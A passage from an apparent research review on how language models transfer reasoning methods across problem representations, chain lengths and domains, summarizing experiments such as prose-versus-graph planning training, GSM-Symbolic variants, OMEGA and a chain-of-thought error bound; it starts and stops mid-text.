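Relevance alone added little or nothing, while combining both sources of strategies by executability added 6.7 points for the smaller model and 4.0 for the larger one. The 6.7-point gain is only 10 more correct attempts out of 150. On the much harder Apex set, Qwen3-8B rose from 8.2 to 13.1 percent. Without the strategies drawn from the record of what had worked on similar problems, Qwen3-8B scored 67.3 percent on the AIME, the same as with no hints.

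Unlike the hints, a full worked example chosen by similarity changed Qwen3-14B's score by less than half a point on each of three benchmarks, and adding more examples did not help. Extra computation sometimes did as well as good hints. With Tree-of-Thoughts, a method that explores several lines of reasoning and keeps the most promising, Qwen3-14B scored 75.0 percent on the AIME and 15.9 percent on Apex, compared with 14.7 percent on Apex with the combined hints. Tree-of-Thoughts generated about two and a half times as much text per problem.

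The gap between how common a strategy is and how useful it is as a hint is smaller in stronger models but does not disappear. Liang and colleagues found that the average difference between a strategy's normalized frequency and its normalized executability was 0.221 for Qwen3-8B, 0.186 for GPT-4.1 and 0.173 for GPT-5.1. How well a hint works also depends on the model family. Advice to look for a geometric invariant had an executability of 0.72 for the GPT models and 0.58 for the Qwen models.

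## Whether a shared method survives a change of representation

Two problems can share a solution method even when one is written as prose and the other as a graph or a computer program. If a shared method is enough for transfer, a model that learns the method from graphs should be able to use it on prose. Lin and colleagues tested this with planning problems and found that transfer often fails.

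### One plan in three forms

Their problems come from AsyncHow, a collection of everyday tasks. A four-step problem of the same kind would be:

> Painting a bedroom takes four steps: (1) buy the paint, 20 minutes; (2) clear the room, 45 minutes; (3) mix the paint, 10 minutes; (4) paint the walls, 60 minutes. Step 1 must come before step 3, and steps 2 and 3 must come before step 4. With unlimited helpers, what is the shortest possible time?

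Adding up all the steps gives 135 minutes, which is too long, because one person can clear the room while another buys the paint. A step can start as soon as everything it depends on is done, so

finish time = the step's duration + the latest finish time among the steps it depends on.

Step 1 finishes after 20 minutes, step 2 after 45 and step 3 after 20 + 10 = 30. Step 4 has to wait for the room, so it finishes after 45 + 60 = 105 minutes, which is the answer.

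In the graph version, each step is a point and each ordering rule is an arrow:

| Point | Arrows lead to | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| START | 1, 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 45 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | END | 60 |

The question is now how long the longest path from START to END takes. The path through steps 1, 3 and 4 takes 90 minutes and the path through steps 2 and 4 takes 105, so the answer is still 105 minutes. In the code version, the prompt contains the same graph with random labels, such as 639 for step 1, and a Python function that finds the longest path. The model has to work out what the function returns.

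The same algorithm solves all three versions, but the solver has different amounts of work to do in each. In the prose version, the goal is to find a shortest time, and the solver has to realize that this equals the length of the longest path. In the graph version, the stated goal is to find the longest path, and the code version also includes the algorithm. A model could therefore learn to solve the graph version without learning to recognize the prose version as a longest-path problem.

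### Training on one form, testing on all three

Lin and colleagues mainly used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and repeated the experiment on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each copy of a model on about 1,364 problems in a single form, using one of the three kinds of SFT or GRPO. They tested it on 225 problems in each form and checked whether it did significantly better than the same model without this training.

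Training on graphs or code usually produced high scores on the same form, but it did not reliably improve scores on prose. Even when transfer to another form was statistically significant, scores there stayed well below those on the training form. GRPO's lead was larger on the training form than on the others. Larger models followed the same pattern. Training on prose worked best for prose, but the two smaller Qwen models still solved only about half of the prose problems.

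One published answer fits the idea that the graph-trained models were missing the first half of the problem. A model trained only on graphs had practiced finding longest paths. When asked how quickly someone could go fishing for the first time, it added up every step instead of finding the longest path, and answered 85 minutes. The correct answer is 80, because buying a pole and buying bait take five minutes each and can happen at the same time.

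Training transferred much better to harder problems than to problems in a different form. Lin and colleagues also trained Qwen models on 802 of the smaller planning problems and tested them on larger ones in the same form. Every training method except SFT on answers alone improved scores on the larger problems.

### Graphs first, then prose

Graph training was useful when prose training followed it. Lin and colleagues used GRPO to train the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model first on graphs and then on prose, and compared the result with prose training alone.

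| Training | Score on prose (%) |
|---|---|
| Prose, 40 steps | 53.8 |
| Prose, 80 steps | 69.8 |
| Graphs, 40 steps, then prose, 40 steps | 78.2 |
| Prose, 40 steps, then graphs, 40 steps | 43.1 |
| Code, 40 steps, then prose, 40 steps | 38.2 |
| Graphs and code, then prose | 53.3 |
| Graphs and prose mixed together, 40 steps | 38.2 |

Compared with 40 steps of prose training alone, adding another 40 steps of prose raised the score by 16.0 points, while adding 40 steps of graph training before the prose raised it by 24.4. The model must therefore have learned something from graphs that helped with prose, even though graph training alone did not help. The order matters, since graph training after prose training left the model 10.7 points worse than prose training alone.

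The two-stage model scored 78.2 percent, the same as GPT-4o, which had no training on the task. When Lin and colleagues rewrote the problems in African American Vernacular English, which neither the two-stage model nor the prose-only model had seen in this training, the two-stage model scored 57.3 percent and the prose-only model 50.7. On one problem about mowing a lawn, the prose-only model followed only one of two paths and answered 75 minutes, while the two-stage model compared both and correctly answered 85.

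The 8.4-point advantage over 80 steps of prose is 19 problems out of 225. It is statistically significant, but the significance test doesn't account for differences between training runs, which may be large. For instance, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 47.1 percent after 40 steps of prose, less than the smaller model. OLMo 2 7B scored 63.1 percent on prose after two-stage training and 61.3 percent after prose-only training, a difference of four problems. Two-stage training had a much larger advantage on the dialect version, where the model scored 56.9 percent versus 43.1 percent after prose-only training.

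Training on code first worked poorly for planning, probably because the model had barely learned the code problems when it switched to prose. After 40 steps, it solved only 33.8 percent of them. Training on graphs first helped with code too. After 40 steps on graphs and 40 on code, the model solved 78.7 percent of the code problems, compared with 37.3 percent after 80 steps on code alone.

The benefit also depended on reinforcement learning. When Lin and colleagues used distillation for the prose stage, the score fell to 46.2 percent. When they used SFT in both stages, the same graphs and prose problems gave almost no benefit. Training on graphs and then prose led to a score of 24.9 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for the same amount of training on prose alone.

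Lin and colleagues then asked whether the model does better on test problems whose graphs resemble those it has learned to solve. Their similarity score gives a weight of 0.4 to the durations two plans share and 0.6 to the connections between steps. After the two-stage training, success on prose problems had a correlation of 0.265 with the similarity of the closest training problems and 0.245 with the number of training problems above a similarity threshold. The researchers conclude that the model generalizes by analogy, in the sense of structure mapping, more than by the quantity of examples.

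A difference of 0.02 is weak support for that conclusion, especially since each figure is the best of nine or ten versions tried. A correlation of 0.265 accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in success. Simple plans also have fewer possible graphs, so an easy problem is more likely to have a close match in the training set. For the model trained only on graphs, neither predictor was related to success on prose.

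### Mathematics and physics

Lin and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment on hard problems from MATH and college physics problems from the SciBench benchmark, each written in both prose and Python. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 steps on one subject in one form.

| Trained on | Mathematics, prose | Mathematics, code | Physics, prose | Physics, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
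| Mathematics, prose | 40.5 | 48.5 | 15.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics, code | 24.0 | 58.5 | 18.0 | 42.5 |
| Physics, prose | 27.5 | 31.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 |
| Physics, code | 31.0 | 41.5 | 28.0 | 59.5 |

In both subjects, the model did much better on prose after training on prose than after training on code. Without the untrained model's scores, we can't tell how much the code training helped or hurt. It is hard to explain by shared methods why the model did better on mathematics in prose after training on physics code (31.0 percent) than after training on mathematics code (24.0 percent).

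Code worked better as a first stage here than it did for planning. A model trained for 20 steps on mathematics code and then 20 on mathematics prose scored 43.5 percent on mathematics in prose, compared with 38.5 percent for a model trained for 40 steps on the prose alone. On physics, which neither model had trained on, they scored 23.0 and 13.5 percent. The mathematics gain may be partly chance, because a model trained for only 20 steps on prose scored 40.5 percent. When the training problems were physics, the two-stage and prose-only models scored within a point of each other on both subjects.

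### Word problems with new numbers

Replacing the names and numbers in a word problem is a far smaller change than turning it into a graph, but Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) argued in *GSM-Symbolic* that even this was enough to make models fail. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models with eight worked examples in the prompt. Most did worse on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0 to 79.1 percent and an early Mistral 7B from 42.0 to 30.5, while GPT-4o barely changed (95.0 to 94.9). Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

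Later work has weakened this conclusion. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models, allowing for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models changed significantly. The new versions also contained larger numbers, and accounting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. The original significance test treated each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the drops are not significant under a test that treats both scores as uncertain.

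Their largest effect came from adding an irrelevant fact, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. GPT-4o then scored 63.1 percent, and some smaller models lost more than 60 points. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, using newly written facts because the originals were never released. The large drop reappeared at first, but it shrank to between 0 and 2 points when the test included only the 117 facts, out of 945, that another model judged truly irrelevant. Many of the other facts could reasonably have affected the answer.

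### Solving problems with symbols

Another way to make a method independent of particular numbers is to train the model without them. Wang and Zhang removed the numbers from the training solutions. *AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025) removed them from the question as well. A larger model first replaces the numbers with symbols. The trained model then writes an explanation in words and equations in symbols, and ordinary software puts the numbers back and calculates the answer. For the baker's problem, the numbers 45, 6 and 4 would become *a*, *b* and *c*. The model would write *d* = 2*a*, *e* = *d* ÷ *b* and *f* = *e* × *c*, and the software would get 90, 15 and 60.

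Training starts with SFT on GSM8K solutions rewritten in this style and continues with GRPO, which separately rewards a correct answer and equations close to those in the reference solution. The equation reward depends on how many symbols would have to change to match the reference. If both sets of equations have 12 symbols and three differ, the model gets 75 percent of the maximum equation reward.

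Gao and colleagues tested the method on GSM-Plus, which contains altered versions of all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The table gives the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the strongest model they tested.

| Method | Original | New numbers | Reworded | Distracting fact added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 91.8 | 84.1 | 90.5 | 76.3 |
| RL on ordinary solutions | 93.4 | 86.0 | 90.4 | 81.5 |
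| AbstRaL | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.9 | 82.3 |
| AbstRaL without RL | 82.3 | 82.1 | 80.0 | 74.5 |
| AbstRaL, equations without words | 70.7 | 67.2 | 69.4 | 55.1 |

With AbstRaL, changing the numbers in the problems made no difference to accuracy, though the model did slightly worse on the original problems than it did with worked examples. The trained model still scored 88.9 percent on the original problems and 88.6 percent with new numbers when it did every step itself, so the outside software isn't the main reason for the stable accuracy. SFT alone removed the gap between original and new numbers, while RL raised the scores on both. For the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), AbstRaL raised the score with new numbers from 34.8 to 46.7 percent.

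Even without AbstRaL, rewording the problems lowered the model's score by only 1.3 points. Changing the form of the solution had a much larger effect. When Gao and colleagues trained the model to write the equations without the explanation in words, its score on the original problems fell from 89.2 to 70.7 percent, although the problems and the underlying method were the same.

AbstRaL's benefits outside GSM8K were mixed. Compared with the original models, it raised the smallest model's score from 30.0 to 34.7 percent on MATH and from 56.0 to 62.7 on SVAMP. The 7-billion-parameter model gained less than a point on each, but its score on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 43.7 to 54.8.

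### Writing the same program twice

A program shows the solution method and leaves the arithmetic to the computer. If a model recognizes that two problems differ only in their numbers, it should write the same program for both. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, using 1,121 GSM8K problems with 6,701 variants and 268 MATH problems with 1,513 variants. They compared accuracy on the originals and the variants and checked whether the errors fell on the same problems, but they did not compare the programs directly.

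| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Solutions in words: original → variants | Solutions as programs: original → variants |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9 → 72.5 | 88.9 → 75.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.7 → 69.0 | 70.0 → 55.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.3 → 72.6 | 94.6 → 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.0 → 73.8 | 96.8 → 77.0 |

Writing programs narrowed the gap for all four models but did not close it. Some of the gap comes from the variants themselves. About 8 percent of the GSM8K variants and 17 percent of the MATH variants have a wrong answer in the answer key, although Zhou and colleagues report that removing them changes the gaps only modestly. New numbers can also lead to an answer such as 3.4 buses when the question needs a whole number. The variant then requires a rounding step that the original did not, so the two problems no longer have exactly the same solution method.

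Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on GSM8K solutions written as programs. In one version of the training data, they replaced the names and numbers with variables. With this version, Llama's score rose from 83.6 to 88.2 percent on the originals and from 69.2 to 74.6 percent on the variants, so the gap between the two barely narrowed. When software rounded the answers where necessary, the score on the variants rose from 76.0 to 83.1 percent.

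The trained models were also more consistent, partly because they made the same mistakes more often. After training, Llama got 48 problems wrong in the original and every variant, up from 20. Zhou and colleagues call this consistency without correctness, which is a little harsh because overall accuracy also improved.

The improvement depended on whether the model wrote its solution as a program or in words. Before training, Llama's program solved the original but failed on at least one variant for 431 problems. Training cut this to 212. When the same models solved the same problems in words, the number hardly changed, from 611 to 584. Training also didn't help with programs for MATH, where accuracy on the variants fell from 61.6 to 59.9 percent.

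### A shared method in an unfamiliar form

These results are compatible with the finding by Goudarzi and colleagues that a shared method helps more than a shared topic, because all of their problems were in prose with worked solutions. A model that learned to use an invariant in combinatorics could rely on similar cues in probability. A model trained on graphs has no such cues when it is given a planning problem in prose, so a shared method may not be enough when the form changes.

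The two experiments don't show whether form matters more than method, because Lin and colleagues always kept the method the same and Goudarzi and colleagues always kept the form the same. To compare the effects of form and method, an experimenter could train one copy of a model on longest-path problems presented as graphs and another on prose problems that need a different algorithm, then test both on longest-path problems in prose.

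The planning results mean that a shared algorithm is not enough for transfer. The model also has to recognize that the algorithm applies and translate the problem into a form it can work with. Someone could still defend the claim that transfer follows structure by counting these steps as part of the structure, so that the prose and graph problems were not fully alike. But researchers would need to list the steps before running the experiment, because otherwise they could attribute almost any failure of transfer to a missing step.

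The success of graph training followed by prose training suggests that graph-trained models lack the ability to recognize graph problems in prose and translate them into graphs. A simple check would be to ask such a model to write out the graph for a prose problem before solving it. In Holyoak and Koh's experiment, a hint was enough to remove the effect of the surface difference between lasers and ultrasound. If a similar instruction let the model solve the prose problems, that would mean the method had carried over and the model had only failed to recognize where to use it.

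## Longer problems built from familiar steps

A model can know how to carry out every step of a solution and still fail because there are so many steps. Suppose it gets each step right 98 percent of the time, its errors are independent, and it never repairs one. It would then solve about 90 percent of 5-step problems (0.98⁵) but only about 67 percent of 20-step problems (0.98²⁰), even though the method is the same. Raising its accuracy per step by only 1.5 points, to 99.5 percent, would raise its success rate on the 20-step problems to about 90 percent.

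Real models don't follow this formula exactly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that their accuracy per step changes over a long task and that they may correct their own mistakes. Steps also differ in difficulty, and in the long puzzles of *LEAD* (2026), errors cluster on a few hard ones. A model that never fails 19 of the 20 steps and fails the other a third of the time still solves 67 percent of the problems, but adding ten more easy steps would not lower that rate. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, therefore treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline rather than an established law.

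### Three kinds of generalization in OMEGA

Problems can go beyond what a model has practiced in ways other than length. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a mathematics benchmark that tests three kinds of generalization, adapted from Margaret Boden's work on creativity. Exploratory generalization means applying a known method to a more complex instance. Compositional generalization means combining skills that the model learned separately. Transformative generalization means switching to a different method when the familiar one no longer works.

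| Kind | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles whose sides lie on sides or diagonals of a regular octagon | Count them in a regular 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count the 5-letter words that three c's, two a's and two t's can form | Count the *n*-letter words that three letters can form, with *n* − 1 copies of each |

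In the transformative example, a solver can split the training problem into cases by the number of c's in the word. The number of cases grows with *n*, so the test problem needs a shortcut. With unlimited copies of each letter, there would be 3ⁿ words. Only the three words that repeat a single letter *n* times need more copies than are available, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. Goudarzi and colleagues taught this complement reasoning with worked solutions, but here no training problem requires it.

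Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems at a time. To test exploratory generalization, they trained the model on the two lowest levels of complexity and tested it on more complex problems of the same kind. Accuracy on Zebra Logic puzzles rose from 30 to 91 percent at the trained levels, and the trained model scored 83 percent on more complex puzzles. In geometry, accuracy rose 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 points at higher levels. Training did not help with some problems, such as the hardest greatest-common-divisor problems, where accuracy stayed at 3 percent whether the model trained on levels 1 and 2 or levels 1 to 4. The levels for these problems depend on the size of the answer, so the model failed on larger versions of a task it had practiced.

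RL improved the separate skills much more than their combinations, where the gain was typically under 6 points. For example, accuracy rose from 13 to 69 percent on problems about rotating polygons and from 6 to 16 percent on problems about matching letter patterns. If these two skills fail independently, a model that combined them perfectly would still solve only 11 percent (0.69 × 0.16) of the problems that use both, so part of the weakness on combined problems may come from the separate skills. The gains also depended on which skills were trained. In a follow-up test, the original pairs of skills produced gains of 7.5 to 15 points on the combined problems, and replacing one or both skills removed most or all of the gain.

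Accuracy on transformative problems hardly improved and often stayed at zero. In the one setting with a notable gain (10 points), the model was still using the familiar method, on variants simple enough for it to work. On matrix rank problems, training raised accuracy by 56 points where the familiar method worked. Where a different method was better, accuracy fell by 30 points from 70 percent. The model apparently had a suitable approach before training and used it less afterwards.

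Later work suggests that the weak results on combined skills can be improved. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-1.7B on puzzle solutions, then gave them all the same RL. One copy learned from five teacher models' solutions, and another from the same number of solutions by a single teacher. After RL, the five-teacher copy solved more of OMEGA's combined problems at every number of attempts they report. It also solved more when the RL used other puzzles and neither training stage included OMEGA problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to more varied solution routes, though the five teachers also differ in style and quality.

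### Combinations that models do learn

Some combinations are much easier to learn. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied the same three categories to programming. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write simulations of bouncing balls with one complication at a time, such as gravity or a moving box. When a problem combined two complications, the trained model solved 60 to 70 percent of the unseen cases, up from almost none before training. It still solved almost no transformative problems, such as those with starting positions that make the ball repeat its path forever. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that a programmer can merge two pieces of simulation code, whereas combining two mathematical skills often requires a new idea.

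Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found a similar ability with operations on text strings. Their models first learned the separate operations, then learned through RL to apply one to the result of another. The models could then handle pairs of operations they had not practiced, and chains of more than two. Training on the same data to predict the next token did not have this effect.

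These successes are compatible with OMEGA's small gains. Sun, Hu and colleagues deliberately chose problems that a model cannot solve by applying two skills one after the other, whereas a model can solve a chain of string operations that way.

### Deeper, wider and reordered word problems

Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues (2025), in *MathGAP*, kept the operations simple and varied how they fit together. They first released the work in 2024, so most of the models they tested are now old. Their software generates word problems from a proof tree, a diagram in which the given facts are the leaves, each calculation joins some facts into a new one, and the answer is the root. A tree's depth is the largest number of calculations between a given fact and the answer, and its width is the number of given facts. Three small examples show the difference:

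- **Depth.** Ana has 6 plums. Ben has 3 more than Ana, and Cara has 2 more than Ben. How many does Cara have?
- **Width.** Ana has 6 plums, Ben has 9, Cara has 11 and Dan has 7. How many do they have together?
- **Nonlinear shape.** Ana has 6 plums, and Ben has 3 more than Ana. Cara has 11, and Dan has 7. Ben has as many more than Eve as Cara has more than Dan. How many does Eve have?

In the depth example, each result goes straight into the next calculation (6 + 3 = 9, then 9 + 2 = 11). In the nonlinear one, the solver has to remember that Ben has 9 while working out that Cara has 4 more than Dan, then combine the two results to get 5.

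Opedal and colleagues tested Mixtral 8x7B, two sizes of Llama 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on 400 problems of each type and size. Accuracy generally fell as the proofs got deeper or wider. Width usually lowered accuracy more than depth did, even though the wide problems need only one long addition. On the deepest nonlinear problems, accuracy approached zero for all five models. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 did better, but Opedal and colleagues still built a test on which these models scored 5 and 11 percent.

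Most models did considerably worse on nonlinear problems of depth 3 than on linear problems of depth 9, although both contain 10 facts, so the number of facts doesn't explain these results. One likely reason is that nonlinear problems require models to retain intermediate results. Another is that they include sentences comparing two differences, which probably appear less often in training data.

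Every model did worse when Opedal and colleagues moved one sentence to the front of a depth-5 problem, even though the facts and calculations stayed the same. Accuracy was highest when the moved sentence came from near the beginning or end of the original problem and lowest when it came from the middle.

Worked examples in the prompt did not consistently help. The prompt contained either no examples, one-step examples, examples with a range of complexities below that of the test problem, or examples as complex as the test problem. When examples were included, there were 12 for linear problems and 5 for nonlinear ones. A range of complexities usually worked better than one-step examples, but even equally complex examples did not always beat having none. Llama 3 8B often did worse with examples because it commented on them instead of answering the question. The examples used the same rules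 as the test problems, so showing a model how to combine two facts may not make it more reliable at doing so ten times in a row.

### A bound on the error of a whole chain

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) asked how a model's errors on familiar steps limit its error on an unfamiliar task made up of those steps. The model has seen examples of every step but never the whole sequence. For instance, it might have learned to translate from English to French and from French to German, and must now translate from English to German.

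They measure errors by loss. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, with a maximum of *B*. The loss on a step is the average over its *k* tokens. If *R*ᵢ is the expected loss on step *i* when everything before it is correct, then for a task with *T* steps

*R*(target) ≤ (*B* × *k* / log 2) × (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₜ),

where the last term in the sum is the loss on step *T*. In words, the expected loss on the final answer is at most the sum of the losses on the steps, multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on how many steps there are.

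The model always writes the token to which it assigns the highest probability. If that token is wrong, the correct one has a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least log 2, and the average loss on the step is at least (log 2) / *k*. The chance of an error on step *i* is therefore at most *R*ᵢ × *k* / log 2. Adding these bounds over all the steps gives an upper bound on the chance of any error, and an error can worsen the final answer by at most *B*.

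This calculation, unlike the one with powers of 0.98, doesn't assume that errors are independent. If each of 20 steps has a 2 percent chance of failing, adding those chances gives a ceiling of 40 percent on the chance that any step fails, compared with 33 percent if errors are independent.

In practice, the steps in the training data may differ from those in the target task. Liang, Yuan and Zhou then add a term *D*ᵢ for each step:

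*R*(target) ≤ (*B* × *k* / log 2) × [total training loss + sampling term + *D*₁ + … + *D*ₜ].

*D*ᵢ is the largest difference, over all predictors that training could produce, between a predictor's loss on the training version of step *i* and its loss on the target version. It is zero when the steps match and can be large when the target requires a kind of step that the training data lacks. The sampling term accounts for having only *n* training examples per step. If the complexity of the predictors is suitably limited, this term grows in proportion to √(*T*/*n*), because one model learns all the steps from the combined data. Four times as many steps would double the term, although the total loss on the steps could still quadruple.

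The result requires that the text before each step contain everything the model needs for that step, and that each step have a fixed number of tokens. It also requires that the training examples be independent and that training show the correct steps. The last condition excludes reinforcement learning and searching through alternative solutions.

The bound is also loose. No loss can exceed *B*, so the first formula is informative only when the step losses add up to less than (log 2) / *k*. With 20 steps of 10 tokens each, the average loss per step would have to be below about 0.0035, which means giving the correct token a probability of about 99.7 percent. The theory explains why familiar steps can carry over to a new sequence, but it can't predict a model's score.

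### Single steps and short chains

To test the idea, Liang, Yuan and Zhou created Atom-Task, in which a model applies a list of operations to a string of Greek letters. The five operations are reversing the string, swapping certain letters, doubling every letter, removing repeats and moving the first letter to the end. For example, removing repeats from αββ gives αβ, doubling every letter then gives ααββ, and moving the first letter to the end gives αββα.

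They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on chains of different lengths while keeping the total number of steps at about 5,000. In every row of the table except the last, the training data showed the result of each step.

| Accuracy (%) after training on | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 3-step chains | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3- and 5-step chains | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
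| 3-step chains, final answers only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

Training on short chains with written steps carried over well to longer chains, but training on final answers alone did not. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Beyond In-Distribution Success* that answer-only training failed on new compound tasks, even with over 10 million examples, and that more finely divided steps helped.

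The accuracy of the model trained on single steps fell much faster with chain length than it would have if accuracy per step were constant. The model solved 91.8 percent of 3-step chains, which implies 97.2 percent accuracy per step. At that rate it would have solved 77 percent of 9-step chains, but it solved only 22.3 percent. One reason may be that the text before each step lists the remaining operations. The training data contained only lists of one operation, so even the first step of a 9-step chain differs from that data, which is the kind of mismatch that *D*ᵢ represents.

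In another test, each model practiced one of the five operations only as a single step, never in a longer chain. Accuracy on 9-step problems ranged from 66.7 percent when that operation was doubling to 87.1 percent when it was reversing. The models had therefore learned to use an operation in sequences where they had never practiced it. No comparable model had practiced all five operations in chains, so it is unknown how much leaving one out affected accuracy.

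When each written step no longer began with the list of remaining operations and the current string, average accuracy fell from 85.4 to 67.6 percent on 7-step chains, but only from 96.9 to 95.6 percent on 3-step chains. This supports the claim that the text must contain the information needed for the next step.

Experiments with reinforcement learning also support training on whole sequences of steps. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of them. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and generally preserved or improved it on single operations, while training on single operations brought little or no gain on sequences. The difference was largest on tasks with branches whose results the model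 had to merge. On these tasks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was almost perfect on single operations, but after training only on those, its performance on the full task soon fell to nearly zero as problems grew.

The models that practiced sequences also carried out more operations per problem, which may have given them an advantage. Atom-Task avoids this by counting individual steps, and training on short chains still worked better. The pattern also holds for ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on joined pairs scored 69.4 percent on joined triples, compared with 40.3 percent after RL on the original problems.

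### New topics, lengths and answer sizes in GSM8K

Liang, Yuan and Zhou also fine-tuned two models on 30,000 problems from MetaMathQA, a large collection of rewritten GSM8K and MATH problems, and tested them on GSM8K. They chose the training problems either at random or for being unlike GSM8K in one respect: the keywords, the number of steps or the size of the answer.

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
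|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.5 | 64.4 |
| Random problems | 39.1 | 79.2 |
| Unusual topics | 37.5 | 78.6 |
| Unusual numbers of steps | 36.6 | 79.5 |
| Unusual answer sizes | 38.7 | 79.1 |
| Random problems, final answers only | 8.2 | 19.4 |

None of the three shifts lowered the score by more than 2.6 points. The small effect of topic fits the shared-method view, but this is an easy test of it because no condition removed a method that GSM8K requires. Liang, Yuan and Zhou describe the setup as a shift within one family of problems, and even the unusual training problems may closely resemble problems in GSM8K. Their complexity measure selects problems with unusually few steps as well as unusually many, so the result can't show whether short solutions prepare a model for long ones.

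### Equal difficulty, different causes

A model can score low because a problem requires a long chain of known steps, an unfamiliar combination of skills, or a method the model lacks, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone. OMEGA places one problem in two categories, depending on what the model has practiced. Counting rectangles in a 12-sided polygon is a more complex instance for a model that has practiced on octagons, but a new combination for one that has practiced polygon geometry and pattern counting separately.

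In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) deliberately produced equal scores that had different causes. Their problems apply a series of additions and multiplications in an unfamiliar number system. In some, the model must find the result, which is easiest working forward, and in others it must find the starting value, which is easiest working backward. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with 2 to 5 operations, one with forward solutions, one with backward solutions and one with a mixture. All three scored about 80 percent. The copies trained on one direction failed mainly on the problems that suited the other, while the copy trained on the mixture used a direction at random.

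The copies diverged after RL on problems with 6 to 9 operations. The mixed copy learned which direction to use and reached at least 95 percent, while the forward copy leveled off at about 60 percent and the backward copy at about 50. Practice could therefore overcome the difficulty of extra length, but it did not teach the forward and backward copies the direction they were missing.

Structure alone can also make a problem hard. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on the number puzzle Countdown. With four numbers, a solution might divide one pair's result by the other's, or divide a single number by a combination of the other three. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were correct 88 percent of the time when they took the first form and 61 percent when they took the second. Both forms use three operations, but the second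 requires the model to write the division before it has worked out what to divide by. The gap was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model (91 and 80 percent).

An experiment that sorts problems by difficulty can put all these cases in the same bin. Sun, Cao and colleagues came close to separating the effects of difficulty and structure on transfer, using puzzles in which a program accepts or rejects strips of colored tape. The target task was to accept strips that contain a given sequence of colors, which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to do in all 128 attempts per problem. After some basic puzzles, they trained one copy of the model to recognize repeated color patterns and another to read the colors as binary digits and compare the number with a threshold.

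The two kinds of practice were about equally hard, judging by the average scores of four language models. After further RL on the target, the copy that had practiced patterns solved nearly all the problems, while the one that had practiced binary numbers still scored low. Shared structure can explain this result, but closeness in difficulty can't. However, the comparison covers only one target and one pair of training tasks, and an average over four other models may not reflect how hard each task was for Qwen.

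## Transfer between mathematics, code and puzzles

Logic puzzles and competition mathematics may share small reasoning operations, though they have no topic in common and rarely share a method as specific as double counting. Suppose an island has knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. A solver can start by assuming that Bob is a knight. His statement would then be true, so Ann would be a knight too, but then she would not have called him a knave. Bob is therefore a knave, and Ann, who told the truth about him, is a knight. Making an assumption, checking it and dropping it if it fails is also useful in geometry and programming, so practice in one domain could help in another.

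### Four domains and sixteen gains

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, each on 5,000 problems from a single domain. The science problems were multiple-choice questions, the logic problems were all about knights and knaves, and the puzzles came in 36 types. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's score changed during training.

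| Trained on | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
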